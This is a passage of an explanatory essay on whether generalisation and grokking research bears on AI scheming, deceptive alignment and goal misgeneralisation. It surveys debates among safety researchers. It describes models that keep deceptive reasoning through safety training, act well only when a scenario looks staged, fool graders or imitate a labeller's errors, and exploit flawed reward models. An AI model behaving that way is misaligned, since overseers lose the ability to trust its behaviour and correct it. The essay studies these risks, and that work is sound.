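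Turner limits his conclusion to models trained first to predict text and then adjusted lightly with human feedback. He excludes systems deliberately trained to act as autonomous agents. Hubinger also thinks deceptive alignment is unlikely in models trained only to predict text, and worries more about later training. They therefore disagree less about text predictors than the tone of their exchange suggests.

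Hubinger now expects more from experiments than from theory. He cites work in which he and his colleagues trained models to reason deceptively, then found that safety training failed to remove the deceptive reasoning from the larger models. Turner objected that the researchers had trained the behaviour in on purpose. The result shows that deception can survive safety training once it exists, but it is weak evidence about whether training would produce it unintentionally.

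### Whether overfitting deserved some weight in advance

Carlsmith defends the hazy argument differently. He accepts that it would have led people to give overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had trained a large network. He does not think this would have been unreasonable, because sensible estimates made in ignorance often turn out to be wrong.

Carlsmith compares the situation to guessing where a man called Bob went for dinner in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it seems sensible to give a Chinese restaurant a high probability. We then learn that Bob played golf last week, when he could have chosen from 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Counting the options would have led us to expect a cinema. But Bob's liking for golf is little evidence about his taste in food, so Carlsmith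 would hardly change the estimate for dinner.

The case would be different if we learned that Bob had gone out of his way to find Mexican food in another city. Overfitting would count against scheming in this way only if we could name a property that training favours and schemers lack. Carlsmith considers a few candidates. Training might favour models that behave similarly on training and test cases, but a schemer pursues the same goal in both. It might favour simple models, but then we have to ask again whether schemers are simpler.

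Belrose answered that the hazy argument still spreads probability roughly evenly over outcomes without specifying the process that produces them. The more steps between the start of training and a finished goal, the less reason she sees to expect an even spread. Carlsmith asked what she would use instead, and gave the example of a town where one of the 1,000 residents is a murderer. With no other evidence, we do seem to want to spread our suspicion widely, even though nobody designed the town to make each resident equally likely to be the murderer.

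Both sides agree that direct evidence about the biases of training would matter more than any counting argument. Carlsmith says it could easily make schemers seem quite unlikely overall. Belrose and Pope give two reasons to think training disfavours schemers. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the chain of if-then reasoning that scheming requires. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Neither reason is decisive. A model that writes out its reasoning can work through a long chain even if each pass through the network is shallow, and language models already learn to respond very differently to inputs that differ by a single word, such as "not".

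### What overfitting says about hidden goals

The rarity of overfitting is good evidence against the assumption that training chooses evenly among the functions that fit the data, but much weaker evidence against hidden goals. A schemer would not overfit in the ordinary sense. It would answer held-out sums correctly, because looking well behaved serves its goal. Good results on held-out cases are about equally likely from a schemer and from a model with the intended goal, so by Bayes' rule they barely change the odds between the two. Only someone who had estimated the chance of scheming by counting functions should become much less worried about it.

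Belrose and Pope argue that deep learning must be strongly biased towards generalising in the way people want, because otherwise it would have no economic value. One commenter gave another explanation for that value: developers have learned to predict how networks generalise. When a model behaves badly on new cases, they work out what the training data lacked, collect more varied examples and try again. This method works for visible failures, but it gives developers no practice with a goal that has never affected behaviour in a test.

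Belrose and Pope also cite a finding by John Miller and colleagues that training performance predicts test performance well, even when the test cases look fairly different from the training cases. Another commenter noted that Miller's graph appears to compare results on ordinary and unusual test cases, and that training scores might predict results on the unusual ones less closely. Either way, we can't tell from accuracy which of two goals an agent is pursuing if both would earn the same score.

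### Goals as descriptions of behaviour

The second half of the essay, which argues against goal realism, is a fallback. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle of indifference only to fundamental variables, meaning those that explain the others. If a network's goal explains its behaviour, we could then spread our probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours. This would rescue the counting argument for scheming, which counts goals, but not the one for overfitting, which counts behaviours. Belrose later explained that the case against goal realism was meant to answer this defence of the scheming argument, and that anyone who already rejects the principle of indifference can ignore the question of whether goal realism is true.

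Belrose and Pope hold that a network learns many heuristics, each of which becomes active in certain contexts, a position they call goal reductionism. They oppose descriptions of learned goals such as Hubinger's. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he distinguished the loss function that developers use to train a model from the objective that the model learns to follow internally, which he calls the mesa-objective. A reductionist might describe the coin agent as having rules for jumping over gaps, avoiding enemies and running right when the way is clear. "It wants to reach the end of the level" would be a convenient summary of these rules, and no separate part of the network would have to contain that aim.

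Philosophers were divided on this long before modern AI. Belrose and Pope count Daniel Dennett, Paul and Patricia Churchland and Alex Rosenberg among those who hold some form of their view. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne report that Cappelen and Dever take the opposing side, arguing that current language models are full cognitive agents with beliefs, desires and intentions.

Belrose and Pope use a puzzle about frogs to argue that precise inner goals do not exist. A frog snaps at small black dots, which in its natural surroundings are usually flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection could not have made frogs aim at flies rather than black dots, because both aims would have led to the same snaps and the same meals. He took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Following Rosenberg, Belrose and Pope reply that frogs have no exact inner aim for selection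 to determine. Evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to produce networks that do the same.

This answer works while the situations stay the same. If someone puts the frog in a tank where the black dots are plastic pellets, it may snap at them and starve, whether or not we say it has an inner goal. One commenter made the same point about people, who now live in surroundings very unlike those they evolved in, and whose fertility rates have fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and about 1.0 in China. A reductionist still has to predict what the frog will do with the pellets, so reductionism does not remove the problem of proxy goals.

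Carlsmith finds the reductionist account of human behaviour incomplete. If he buys a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York, he has a representation of the trip and of how the ticket helps him make it. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, added that some change to a person's brain could presumably make that person coherently pursue a different goal, even if brains contain no neat slot for goals. People also scheme, so anyone who argues that AI systems will not scheme has to identify a difference between them and us. Belrose replied to a critic that she and Pope had not meant to deny that some AI systems would be well described as having goals.

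### The cost of a goal slot

Some discussions of scheming treat a model as if it had a general engine for achieving goals and a separate slot that holds the current goal, so changing the goal in the slot would redirect the whole engine. Carlsmith describes this structure in his report. Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce it because the structure is inefficient.

One argument that networks learn heuristics rather than an inner goal comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. A system that can pursue any goal has to learn facts irrelevant to its present goal, in case another goal needs them. It cannot take shortcuts that work for only one task, or store ready-made responses to recurring situations. For example, an agent that always has to reach the right-hand end of a video game level can do very well with rules about gaps and enemies. If it also had to be ready to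 find any object anywhere in the level, it would need something like a map and a way to search it, which would earn no extra reward.

Whether shortcuts take up less space than a general planner depends on the training. Millidge says that specialising takes few resources when there are only one or a few things to do well. But if an agent receives a different instruction in every episode, such as "fetch the key" or "open the blue door", a set of shortcuts for each one soon takes up more space than a general planner that reads the instruction. The argument that shortcuts save space is therefore stronger for narrow agents than for general assistants. Even then, an assistant's planner might only hold the user's latest request in its goal slot, rather than a permanent goal of the model's own.

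### A hospital planner with an inner objective

Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner objective might have little influence on behaviour even where one exists. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past cases estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. The explicit objective inside this system is to minimise lawsuits, but its behaviour also depends on which plans the language model tends to propose.

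Suppose that one proposal in a million is to keep cleaning the operating room and never begin the surgery, and that the classifier gives this plan the best possible score. With N = 10, the proposals will almost never include such a plan, and the system will usually choose a sensible operation. With N = 10 million, they will include about ten, and the system will choose one of them. More search has produced a plan that exploits a flaw in the classifier, rather than a clever campaign against lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery. This is because the classifier learned from old records which features separate safe plans from risky ones, and a plan full of cleaning and checking matches the safe features better than a plan that mentions blackmail.

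The example shows that we cannot predict a system's behaviour from its inner objective alone. However, much of the result depends on the choice of classifier, which scores plans by how closely they resemble past plans. If the system instead used an accurate model of the world to predict whether each plan would end in a lawsuit, blackmail might score very well. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that a real inner search would look different from their example, but they expect the same basic dynamics, in which the system uses scores from an internal classifier to select its computations. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether networks learn to score familiar features or predicted consequences. A system could also cause harm without scheming, as a hospital would if it never performed surgery.

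### What the view predicts in new situations

On the reductionist view, we should look to a model's training data to predict its future goals. Belrose and Pope argue that almost all AI training teaches a model to imitate some distribution of behaviour. They include reinforcement learning because the agent in effect imitates its own more successful attempts and moves away from those that earned less than expected. If the training data show someone pursuing a goal, a model that has learned the data well will behave in ways that fit a similar goal.

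On this view, a model in an unfamiliar situation should fall back on patterns it learned in similar situations. Its apparent goal may change with the context, so that it is cautious in a conversation that looks like medical advice and reckless in one that looks like a thriller. A single hidden aim that stayed the same across all contexts would be surprising. Belrose and Pope leave open which patterns will guide the model when several apply, and how they will combine when it works on its own for a long time.

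These open questions include the cases that matter most for goal misgeneralisation. The coin agent's successful attempts fit both "run to the coin" and "run to the end of the level". Reductionists and supporters of the compression view therefore both need a theory of inductive bias to predict what the agent will do when the coin moves.

On the heuristics view, low memorisation may also be weaker evidence of a coherent aim than the earlier calculation implied, because a bag of heuristics can store very little about individual cases and still have no coherent aim. The earlier calculation treated low memorisation as three times as likely in models that stay coherent, which cut the probability of no coherent aim from 40% to 18%. If it were only 1.2 times as likely, that probability would fall only to about 36%, with 32% for each of the two goals.

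### Agents that plan

Several commenters on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* thought the view fitted systems that imitate much better than systems that plan. One asked whether Belrose and Pope believed that AI systems would fail to learn goal-directed reasoning even if developers trained them directly on tasks that require it, or that developers would never train them on such tasks. Another argued that people who expect agents to fall back on familiar behaviour are thinking of agents that learn only which actions to take. An agent that also learns a model of its environment can work out the consequences of actions it has never tried, and may then carry out a plan with many steps that appears nowhere in its training.

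We could describe a chess program with an enormous table of behaviours, such as taking a knight with a bishop in one position and castling in another. "It is trying to win" is far shorter and makes similar predictions. A reductionist can accept this as a useful summary. But we can also predict from it that the program will give up its queen in a position no one has ever seen, if that forces checkmate, even though keeping the queen is better in most games. If the program searches ahead and scores the resulting positions, a programmer could reverse the scoring rule, and the same search would select moves that lead to a loss. Such a program does have a goal slot, though it was built by engineers rather than learned in training.

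The dispute is therefore about what kind of computation training produces. If a network mostly matches new situations to old ones, its training data are the best guide to what it will do. If it predicts outcomes and chooses among them, we have to know which outcomes it favours, and its past actions may be a poor guide to how it will bring them about. A network could also plan in some contexts and rely on heuristics in others.

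### How to tell the two apart

Belrose and Pope say that goal realism leads only to unfalsifiable speculation about an "inner actress" with alien motives. As one commenter replied, that would be true only if researchers could never examine a network well enough to check for such motives. The goal-slot picture makes the fairly strict prediction that researchers should be able to alter some part of the network so that the agent pursues a different outcome, with its skills intact, across many situations and without further training. Researchers have partly managed this with a maze-solving network. If an alteration redirected the agent in only a few contexts, or just made it clumsy, the heuristics view would fit better.

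Experimenters can also test behaviour without examining the network's internals. They could train an agent to reach an outcome by certain routes, then block those routes and leave open one that requires a sequence of actions it has never used. An agent that plans towards the outcome should find the new route, while one that relies on heuristics should repeat its old moves or fail. They could then change features of the surroundings that are irrelevant to the task, such as the colours of the walls. If the agent pursued a different outcome each time, crediting it with a single goal would be misleading. Consistent choices, like those of Brown and Young's maze agents, are harder to interpret, because either an inner goal or a stable set of heuristics could produce them.

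## The view that generalisation shows competence but not aim

The competence view starts from the observation that a network that has only memorised a route through one maze can't pursue any goal in a different maze, not even a wrong one. A network has to generalise before it can skilfully pursue the wrong goal, so evidence that it generalises doesn't show that it has the right one.

### What goal misgeneralisation requires

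Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralisation. First, the training environment must vary enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise, reinforcement learning tends to produce an agent that has memorised simple sequences of actions, which stop working when the situation changes. Second, some proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Even when both conditions hold, the agent may still learn the intended goal.

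Both conditions are easy to meet, because almost every practical task needs varied training and complicated environments contain many proxies. Langosco and colleagues therefore expect the outcome to depend mostly on inductive bias, which may favour a proxy because it relies on simpler features or yields reward more often.

Low memorisation suggests that the training was varied enough. In the earlier calculation, finding low memorisation raised the probability of a proxy goal from 30% to 41%, and the probability of the intended goal by the same amount. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system does 1 unit of harm if it has no coherent aim, 10 if it has a proxy goal, and none if it has the intended goal. The expected harm is then 3.4 units before the finding and about 4.3 after it. The finding should therefore lead the investigator to think the system more likely to be useful, but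 also to expect more harm from it.

Varied training may make an agent more skilled without teaching it anything about the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained their coin-fetching agent on 100,000 generated levels, which made it good at getting past obstacles, but another 100,000 of the same kind would have taught it nothing more about the goal. The competence view would be wrong if varied training that never distinguished the intended goal from another one still reliably moved agents towards the intended goal.

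### Agents and devices on a grid

Langosco and colleagues checked their definition of goal-directed behaviour on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where an agent can move up, down, left or right. The definition compares two probabilities for a path τ:

p<sub>agt</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>R</sub> p(τ | R) η(R)

p<sub>dev</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>d</sub> p(τ | d) η(d)

The first is the agent mixture. Each reward function R is 1 on a single square and 0 everywhere else, and the prior η(R) weights these functions equally. An agent with goal R takes the best step towards its square with probability 1 − ε and a random step otherwise. The calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so it covers agents ranging from those that always take the best step to those that always move at random.

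The second is the device mixture. A device d is a fixed table that gives one move for each type of square ahead (empty, wall, start or goal). For example, a table might amount to "go straight until you reach a wall, then turn left". Every table gets the same weight, with the same allowance for random steps. If agents and devices start out equally likely, the probability that a path came from an agent is p<sub>agt</sub> / (p<sub>agt</sub> + p<sub>dev</sub>).

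The researchers then wrote rules to generate four types of path. In the table, a lower number in the middle columns means the mixture makes the path more probable.

| Path | −log p<sub>agt</sub> | −log p<sub>dev</sub> | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal, which is in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the training position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
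| Random steps, then a memorised route if the path crosses it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The third row represents a policy that knows one route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Placed somewhere else, it moves at random for up to 50 steps and follows the route only if it happens to reach it. Any particular sequence of 50 random choices among four directions has a probability of 4<sup>−50</sup>, whose negative logarithm is 69.3. Neither mixture therefore explains the path much better than chance, though the device mixture does slightly better than the other. The score is low because the policy wanders. From its usual start, the same policy would have gone straight to the goal and looked like an agent, so the test exposes memorisation only when the experimenter changes the situation.

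The wrong-goal policy and the robust policy get the same score. An observer can use Bayes' rule to infer from a path which square the agent was heading for, but not whether the designers wanted it to go there. Langosco and colleagues use the reward in the new environment to tell the two policies apart.

It is harder to predict the agent's goal in advance. While the goal stays in its training position, both policies take the shortest route to the same square, so their paths all belong in the first row. Observing even a million of these paths would not change the odds between the two policies.

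Because the paths came from written rules rather than trained networks, the test doesn't measure how often training produces each policy. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is hard to use outside a small grid. It requires a sensible prior over all possible goals, the sums soon become too large to compute, and groups of agents don't fit the division into agents and devices.

### How better predictions can make things worse

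*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) discusses an agent with two learned models. A transition model predicts the next state of the world from the current state and the agent's action, and a reward model estimates how good each state is. PlaNet, an agent from 2018, has roughly this design. At each step it generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, adds up the estimated rewards, and refines its plan towards the highest-scoring ones.

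Improving the transition model should make capability failures rarer. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong outcome. For example, a delivery robot's reward model might count a parcel as delivered once the robot is no longer holding it. A robot with a poor transition model might get stuck in doorways and keep most of its parcels, while one with an excellent transition model could work out that the quickest way to get rid of them is to tip them all into the river beside the depot.

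The argument is clearest when the two models are separate parts. Ngo and colleagues treated it as an open question whether a single network trained by reinforcement learning plans in a similar way, and Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a clean division. But if goals are defined by behaviour, the same problem arises when a set of heuristics gets better at emptying the robot's hands.

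Ngo and colleagues argue that a model doesn't choose its own goal, so even one capable enough to realise what its developers wanted won't necessarily adopt that as its goal. The training algorithm selects for low loss and for whatever else its inductive biases favour, such as simplicity. A model can therefore understand its developers' wishes perfectly even if this selection never tied its behaviour to them.

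They do give an example of a goal that generalised well. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French, which suggests that it had learned something like obedience in general. But it gave competent answers to questions its developers didn't want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes, and Shah and colleagues have conjectured that this was goal misgeneralisation. A broad tendency to follow instructions could explain both results, though the developers wanted only the first.

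### Two goals with the same best actions

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every condition used in training. They say the second goal diverges substantially from the first if, under some condition not used in training, every policy that is optimal for the second performs very badly on the first.

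Friedl and colleagues consider a training method that may produce any agent that is optimal under all the training conditions. They prove that if the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, the method may produce an agent that keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the divergent goal. They contrast this with a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which takes the agent's goal as given and shows that an agent able to act optimally under every change of conditions must have learned how its environment works, including what causes what. Full competence therefore guarantees accurate knowledge of the world, but it does not determine what the agent will use that knowledge for.

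The proof of ambiguity follows almost directly from the definitions, and it shows only that training may produce an agent with an unintended goal, not how likely that is. It depends mainly on the assumption that training could produce any of the optimal agents. Supporters of the compression view reject that assumption because they think training favours the simplest one. The result still shows what developers would have to change. They could train under conditions where the two goals require different actions, or find a training method whose biases favour the intended goal.

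Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent would score perfectly either by saying whether the code works or by saying what the engineer would say. These two policies differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is the code the developers most need help with.

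By a second theorem, if the engineer makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent must simulate the engineer, not just may. Suppose there are 10,000 pieces of code and the engineer mislabels 100 of them in a predictable way. An agent that predicts the engineer's labels gets the 100 marks that an honest agent loses. Unlike in goal misgeneralisation, the proxy here scores higher in training than the intended goal does.

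### Two asymmetries between ability and values

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares writes that one of the main technical challenges is that capabilities tend to generalise better than alignment (the match between a system's goals and what people want from it). Lucius Bushnaq gave two reasons for this in 2026. He doesn't think overfitting is the main obstacle to alignment, so on his account low memorisation rules out only a lesser problem. He also expects the simplicity bias of training to help good values generalise much less than it helps ability.

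His first reason is that general ability lowers almost any loss, whereas good values do not. Training environments always contain things their designers didn't foresee, such as bugs, wrong labels and unexpected strategies, but models can still gain ability from them. If developers meant to train a model on weather records and loaded the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model would be worse at reciting the weather but would still know more than before. Even a model that learns to fool its graders may become more capable by doing so.

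A small flaw in the training signal matters much more for values. Bushnaq imagines a model with something like human empathy that spends part of its time wondering whether solving another ten million calculus problems is the right thing to do. A model that cares only about the problems would score slightly better, so training would favour it. Graders may also reward agreeableness more than sincerity. A model with the values its developers wanted would then score lower, because it would sometimes tell graders things they didn't want to hear. In both cases the problem arises during training, before the model is given any unfamiliar input.

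One reply is that developers also build loss functions from human preferences, so training pushes values in the right direction just as it pushes ability. This is true to the extent that the feedback is accurate. But Bushnaq argues that errors in the feedback harm ability much less than they harm values, because nearly every task rewards ability, while only feedback designed for the purpose rewards the intended values.

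The second reason is that a model can correct its mistakes after training. Suppose a model has learned a general algorithm for logarithms, along with a bad heuristic that the answer usually starts with 2. It uses the heuristic while designing a suspension bridge, and the simulated bridge behaves absurdly in a storm. The model can trace the error to the logarithm and redo the calculation without the heuristic. It has a reason to do this whatever its goal is, because wrong answers get in the way of almost any plan.

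Suppose training meant to instil kindness also taught a model to make people dependent on it. The model may notice this tendency, but no failed simulation will show that it is a mistake. The model's existing values determine whether it removes the tendency, keeps it or blends it with kindness into something new. A strong enough desire to have the values its trainers intended would solve the problem, but the trainers would first have to instil that desire.

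Bushnaq sees the same contrast in people. Adrenaline helped our ancestors escape from tigers but can spoil a mathematics test, and people who want to pass try to calm down. Sexual desire helped our ancestors reproduce, but people who use contraception don't usually feel they should correct the mismatch. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope rejects a related analogy, arguing that the explosion of human abilities had causes specific to evolution, so we shouldn't expect AI abilities to explode in the same way. His argument weakens predictions of a sudden jump, but the contraception example doesn't depend on how fast human abilities grew.

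The self-correction argument applies best to systems that can check their work and try again. A model that must answer at once, without tools, can't discover its mistake about the logarithm. Agents that run code and see the results can discover such mistakes, so the gap between ability and values should be widest for them. But both of Bushnaq's reasons rest on imagined cases, and he doesn't estimate how large the effect is in real training.

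### The case that alignment generalises further

Beren Millidge defends the opposite claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He thinks judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so a system's judgement should stay reliable in situations too hard for it to handle. For example, a person who doesn't know how to make a dangerous virus can still firmly oppose making one.

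Part of Millidge's evidence comes from reward models, which developers train to predict human ratings and then use to supply rewards. A reward model is often a small network, or even a single layer, attached to a much larger language model. If such a small addition is enough, the large model must already contain most of what is needed to judge good and bad outcomes. Millidge also thinks language models can judge whether an action is ethical about as well as people can, because people constantly write about their values and the models learn from that writing.

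He adds comparisons with mathematics, where checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and with children, who know what they want long before they can get it. Uncertainty is also easier to handle when judging than when acting. A cautious system can treat any outcome it is unsure about as bad, but it can't act effectively in an uncertain world with such a simple rule.

These arguments show that a capable model will probably understand human values, but they are less convincing about which goal will guide its actions. A reward model's small layer has to pick out some combination of the larger model's features, and "what people value" may fit the ratings no better than "what raters approve of". Caution helps only when the system detects its own uncertainty, and an agent heading confidently for the wrong square isn't uncertain. The ease of checking doesn't help with the engineer's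 labels either, because the engineer can't see the subtle faults.

Millidge acknowledges that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that combines planning with learned habits. He also warns that a reward model may have flaws that a more powerful system would find if developers trained it to maximise the reward without restraint. This warning is similar to Ngo and colleagues' point about better planning, and it implies that a reward model good enough for today's system may fail with a more capable one.

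Steven Byrnes compares the two positions in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He thinks the optimists are right that a system robustly motivated to be helpful could apply that motivation in a wide range of situations, including ones its developers never considered. The pessimists doubt that the motivation will be robust, especially in a system that keeps developing new ideas and options on its own. Millidge could therefore be right about what happens once a system has the right motivation, even if Bushnaq is also right about why that motivation is hard to instil.

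A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that language models receive a far more detailed account of human values than evolution gave people, including millions of personal stories, court judgments and philosophy books, as well as developers' written rules for behaviour. Byrnes answered that the changes he worries about haven't happened yet, so the good behaviour of current models can't show whether he is right. This is a fair point, but it also means that his pessimism hasn't been tested.

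### Whether good concepts make good values simple

Specifying human values from scratch takes a long description, but the commenter on Hubinger's talk argued that a model that already has a concept of them only needs to refer to that concept. The intended goal might then be very simple to add.

But the same stock of concepts makes many proxies simple too. If a 50-bit label can pick out any concept in the model, as in Carlsmith's estimate, then "what people value" and "what raters approve of" take about the same number of bits to specify. Which goal the model learns then depends on which fits the training data better. In the free-energy formula, two solutions with equal λ differ only in nL. After 100,000 examples, a goal whose loss is lower by just 0.0001 per example is e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, times as probable as the other, whether it is the proxy or the intended goal.

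Good concepts therefore make accurate feedback more important. Millidge's optimism is reasonable if developers can reward people's actual values slightly more often than the closest imitations of them. If Bushnaq is right that graders consistently reward the imitations, collecting more feedback of the same kind will make the model more likely to learn an imitation. Neither case depends on how much the model has memorised.

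*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training a system on decisions such as whether to evade human control, or how to run the world if it got the chance, in many different contexts. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, this adds conditions under which the intended goal and its rivals would lead to different actions. The proposal also warns that the training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. A system that recognised the situations as staged could earn full reward by behaving well whenever a situation looked staged, and that policy would again fit all of its training.

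## Whether training settles on one general algorithm

The compression view depends on training reaching much the same solution regardless of chance events along the way. Hubinger's main evidence for this is grokking, in which small networks first memorise their training sums and then learn an exact algorithm. Researchers now have a fairly good explanation of why the algorithm replaces memorisation in those networks. It's less clear that this always happens, that the algorithm is always the same, or that any of this applies when two different rules fit the data.

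### The discovery of grokking

Researchers at OpenAI discovered grokking in 2021. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on part of a table of results and tested it on the rest. Their best-known example is division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and returns to 0 after 96, as a clock returns to 1 after 12. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

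Trained on half the table, the network got nearly all its training cases right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000, and took until around step 1,000,000 to get nearly all the unseen cases right. With less training data, it took longer to generalise. In a task about combining permutations, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data increased the typical time to generalise by 40–50%.

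Some networks never generalised. The network trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 only memorised its examples, even with 95% of the table and the full training budget. Hubinger's inference therefore rests on the operations where grokking happened.

### How a network adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a one-layer transformer had learned when it grokked addition modulo 113. The transformer's method is easier to follow modulo 12, where 10 + 3 = 1.

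The network places the numbers around a circle, and with 12 numbers each is 30° further round than the one before. It stores each position as a cosine and a sine. The number 10 is at 300°, which gives (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, which gives (0, 1). The network then uses two trigonometric identities to add the angles:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

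The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, the position of the number 1. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the point.

On this circle the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, 0 and 2. The network therefore repeats the calculation on other circles, where the numbers are in a different order, and adds up the scores. The table uses a second circle on which each number is 150° further round than the one before.

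| Candidate answer | Score on first circle | Score on second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 or 9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 6 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead grows from 0.13 to 1. With 113 numbers on a single circle, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, so extra circles matter even more. Nanda and colleagues' network used five. Removing any one of the five from the network's output sharply raised its error, and removing everything except the five lowered its error by 70%. This is strong evidence that they had found the algorithm the network used.

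Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could track it during training. They measured how well the network did using only the five circles, and how well it did on its training sums without them. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, the algorithm formed gradually and the network relied more and more on the circles, but its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. That accuracy jumped only in the next stage, when weight decay removed most of what the network had memorised.

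*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports an even larger gap between what a network contains and how it scores. It studied a simpler type of network, including some trained with so many wrong labels that they never generalised. These networks scored 0.40%, but idealised copies built from the wave patterns in their weights scored 95.8%. The researchers had to know the form of the right algorithm to build the copies, so the networks themselves were still far from being able to add. But a general algorithm may already be forming with little sign of it in the test score.

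### The cost of memorising

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why the general circuit replaces the memorised one. With weight decay, training minimises

prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Once a network gets every training case right, it can still reduce its prediction error by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights, and training strengthens efficient circuits at the expense of others.

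A memorising circuit has to store something for nearly every new training case, so its sum of squared weights grows with the dataset. A general circuit already handles the new cases, so its sum stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising needs 1 unit of squared weight for every 100 training examples, while the general circuit always needs 20 units. With 1,000 examples, memorising needs only 10 units, but with 4,000 it needs 40, twice as much as the general circuit. Both need 20 units at 2,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size.

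Grokking also requires the network to learn the general circuit more slowly than the memorising one, so that it memorises first. In a simplified simulation, Varma and colleagues made both circuits equally quick to learn, and the delay before generalisation disappeared. When they made the general circuit less efficient than the memorising one, the general circuit never took over.

They then tested real networks to see how large the weights had to be for memorising and for the general algorithm. To isolate memorising, they trained networks on random labels, which no rule predicts. These networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while networks that relied on the general algorithm did not.

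The theory also predicted that if a network has already grokked and training continues on a dataset below the critical size, it should lose its general algorithm, because memorising becomes the more efficient solution. Nobody had reported this effect before Varma and colleagues found it and called it ungrokking. Accuracy on the full table fell from 100% to nearly zero, although every example in the smaller dataset was correct. The dataset size at which this happened was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicted.

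The two circuits can coexist when the training set is close to the critical size. Of 200 runs trained on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, at least 6 ended with only partial accuracy on unseen sums, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. One example levelled off at 83%.

Ungrokking is arguably better evidence for low path dependence than grokking. The networks began the second stage of training with a perfect algorithm and lost it anyway, so the current data mattered more than their history. Near the critical dataset size, however, random differences between runs affected which circuit was more efficient and therefore how each run ended.

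This account, like Pope's proposal that training favours general circuits because they help with more training cases, explains why a network would learn a general circuit instead of memorising. It does not explain which of two goals the network will learn when both lead to the same behaviour in training. Only memorising becomes less efficient as the data grows, so more data of the same kind would not change which goal's circuit was more efficient.

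### Memorising and generalising at once

A network can also keep both a memorising circuit and a generalising one. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition with some of the correct labels replaced by random ones. In one set of runs, they trained on half of the addition table and corrupted 35% of those labels. Without weight decay, the network learned nearly all the wrong labels and also got nearly all the unseen sums right.

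The two abilities depended on different neurons. Some neurons had regular, wave-like weights, as the circle algorithm requires, while others had irregular weights. When Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons starting with the most irregular, the network stopped reproducing the wrong labels but still got unseen sums right. When they started with the most regular, it lost the ability to add but still reproduced the wrong labels. The separation was much cleaner than in the language models of *Reason to Rote*, where memorised errors and correct reasoning shared many of the same parts.

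With weight decay, the network began to give the correct answers to mislabelled sums, so its training accuracy fell to about 65% while its accuracy on unseen sums stayed at 100%. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect. Batch normalisation left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their output.

How much these networks had memorised was therefore a poor indicator of whether they could add, and depended largely on the penalty on their weights.

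### Whether grokking needs weight decay

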